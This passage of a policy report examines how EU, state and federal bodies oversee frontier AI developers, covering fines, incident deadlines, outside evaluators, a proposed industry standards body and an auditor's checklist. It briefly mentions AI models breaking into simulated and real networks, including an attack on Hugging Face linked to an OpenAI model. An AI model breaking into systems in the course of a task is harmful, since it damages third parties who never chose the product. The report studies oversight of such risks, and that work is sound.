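The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the invented company had a turnover of $10 billion, it could be fined up to $300 million, far more than the $40 million it would lose by delaying a launch for eight weeks.

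The AI Office began in late August by asking leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on sale. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* distinguishes these requests from others about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. On 6 November, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

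The Office also receives its main report on a new model late. Signatories must explain why the risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed, but they can do so on the day of release. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter one in the meantime. In the Friday case, the Office might first read about the two successful break-ins at ten on Tuesday. It could then demand changes or a recall, but the launch wouldn't have needed its approval.

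Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's drafting groups supported a proposal for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They also complained that nobody had the job of tracking developments at the frontier. A year later the Commission was adding 38 people to the Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

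Before August, the Commission needed the companies' consent to examine their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to one of its cyber models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no agreement. The Commission can now insist on access, but in September it was still building secure environments for its own tests.

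### Three state laws and a White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists their common duties as publishing a safety framework, issuing transparency reports, reporting critical safety incidents and registering with state regulators.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
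|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 1 January 2028 |

None of these duties sets a budget for safety work or makes a company halt at a given level of capability. In California, a company's framework must specify its internal governance structures, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a similar requirement for Illinois. A company could probably meet either requirement by describing a committee, without naming the person who has to decide or that person's deputy.

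These laws make it riskier for a company to break its promises, because a state can penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework. But they also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. For example, a company that promises a "timely" decision, rather than one within 24 hours, can almost never be clearly late.

The Illinois audit has the same limitation, since the auditor checks whether the company has complied with its own framework. Still, it improves on the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Illinois also requires large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and to send summaries of those concerns to officers and directors every quarter. That could expose a product team that repeatedly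 ignores its evaluators, but a quarterly summary would come too late for a concern that needs action within days.

The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. The invented company would save far more than that by breaking a promise to delay its launch for eight weeks, though a public finding against it might also drive away customers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Illinois and New York acts both expressly rule out private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm.

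At the federal level, the companies have made only a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor and a board committee would be useful, but no court can enforce the accord.

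The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December, from a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland, are more general still. They call for human accountability and prudence at the frontier but are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

### Where a warning goes when it leaves the company

On Friday evening the invented company probably wouldn't have to tell any government about its result. The reporting deadlines apply only to incidents, and a model that breaks into a simulated network hasn't harmed anybody. Officials would learn of the result after the company had already decided to launch, through the European model report or the risk assessment that California requires before a release.

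If the model broke into a real network, the Code's reporting deadlines would apply. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report incidents later. For the Hugging Face attack, the five days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked it to their model, although they had seen suspicious activity on 27 June.

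The Illinois reporting period starts somewhat earlier, when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable law enforcement or public safety authority. These reports go to officials in Europe or the American states, so the Australian government would not have learned of OpenAI's discovery about the Medicare portal any sooner through them alone.

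| Office | What reaches it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | Demand information, test models, require changes or a recall, and fine the company |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Pass reports on; the attorney general seeks penalties |
| Illinois emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident reports and audit reports | The attorney general seeks penalties |
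| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Results of tests that developers agree to | Advise |
| UK AI Security Institute | Results of tests that developers agree to | Advise |

California's emergency office may receive very little information about an incident. Under the codified law on CounselStack, a legal database, a report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state can share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, but the public can't obtain it through a records request. Companies also send the office confidential summaries of the danger posed by their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. If one of those summaries were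 alarming, the office could warn other officials but couldn't order the company to stop using the model.

The federal centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. It examines frontier models but has no general power to block a launch. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, which left it without a permanent head. People in the industry also doubt that it has enough money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models.

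Britain has nearly the opposite problem to Brussels. The chairs of the European drafting groups praised the UK AI Security Institute for recruiting leading researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce. According to The Decoder, the institute was the only public authority in Europe that had tested Claude Mythos directly. In September the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She may be able to get a warning to ministers quickly, but they would then have to persuade the developer to act or find a power in a law written for another purpose.

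So a warning can easily reach skilled people who have no authority, much as warnings reached field staff in Somalia. A government could reduce the problem without a large new regulator. It could name a minister to receive urgent findings from its testers, and let that minister postpone a release for, say, 14 days while a court or an independent panel reviews the evidence. That would give the invented company enough time to repeat its tests. An unnecessary order would cost the company about $10 million, so the minister should have to publish reasons afterwards.

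### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside a company might learn of a warning before any government does. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic. An evaluator with that access could read the messages before a launch and see whether anyone had overruled the safety staff.

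By December, METR's study inside Anthropic had provided part of this, as had OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. But outsiders can't yet tell whether any evaluator sees what an ordinary employee would see shortly before a launch.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer but may still want next year's contract. The companies could pay into a common fund and let its trustees appoint the evaluators. Each evaluator could also move to another company after two years, before friendships with the developer's staff make it awkward to criticise a launch.

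Evaluators also need permission to warn someone outside the company. Under the Code, a company's disclosure procedure can't normally delay or block publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A six-week wait is tolerable for a research paper but too long for an urgent warning. The evaluators' contract should therefore let them contact the AI Office or another named authority immediately, without asking the company first.

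### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a body to set common rules, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

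According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the most detailed account of the plan, SAFA's main tasks would be to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Membership was also unsettled in late September, and SAFA doesn't appear to have opened by early December.

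SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Members' fees pay for much of FINRA's work, and if SAFA copied this, the companies would be funding their own supervisor. FINRA can still be strict because American law requires most brokers to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI company that disliked a ruling from SAFA could leave. To make leaving harder, the companies could each pay a large deposit, which they would lose if they left while a warning was open.

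The three companies had first tried to set up a system with the government. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Zuckerberg also rejects industry-wide coordination on safety. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, without a private or public body governing them all. This approach has some merit when the danger mostly affects a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere. It works much less well for an agent that breaks into a stranger's network, because the stranger never chose the product. Meta's signing of the White House accord was consistent with its position, since each company polices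 itself under the accord.

A different objection is that SAFA could protect its founders from competition. It would help decide which models count as "frontier" and what testing they need, and 李 reports a worry that this could exclude rivals, especially developers of open models. A $5 million test would be a minor expense for Google but might put a small company out of business. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the first assessments, so SAFA might also initially omit some of the models that concern people most. To limit both problems, SAFA could set its thresholds by capability alone, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and give the founders a minority of votes.

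Regulators can also take on too much. The chairs of the European drafting groups wrote the Code for about five to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. An office with a few dozen safety specialists would then spend much of its time on models that pose little danger. Officials who can recall a model could also be tempted to use that power in a trade dispute. A right of appeal and published reasons would help, and they are easier to demand from a public regulator than from a private body whose members can meet in secret.

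### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor can learn only a little from the policy itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws on the Code and California's law, with sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. A company could quickly adapt it into a respectable document that nobody ever used. The auditor should therefore ask for records that people create only when they use the arrangement. Signatories to the Code must already keep track of their key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

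| What to check | What a paper arrangement has | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | A committee or a job title | A named person and deputy, and a phone log showing that one of them answered an unannounced weekend call |
| Independent finding | A statement that evaluators are independent | Signed findings, earlier drafts, and a contract that stops the product team from dismissing the signatory |
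| Staff | A promise of adequate staffing | A transfer list less than a month old, and confirmation from the managers who would lose those people |
| Computing power and money | A percentage or an annual budget | System logs showing that researchers gave up the chips within an hour, and accounts showing what the company charged to the reserve |
| Time limit | A promise to decide promptly | The times of the evaluators' report and the decision, for every warning that year |
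| Default action | A sentence in the plan | A dummy launch that the release software blocked because an approval was missing |
| Restarting work | "When we are confident" | Criteria with a date before the halt, and a count of every test, including failed ones |
| Changing a threshold | A list of revisions | The date of each change beside the dates of open warnings, with the outsider's written consent |
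| Telling outsiders | A general duty to report | A contact list for each authority, and the time between discovery and first notice |

The auditor should choose the day of the weekend call and the dummy launch, because a company that knows the date can make sure everyone is ready. The auditor needn't reject the arrangement after one failure if the company finds the cause and passes a second surprise test. If the company has had several real warnings, the auditor should also interview the evaluators who reported them, without their managers present, and ask what happened after they sent their reports.
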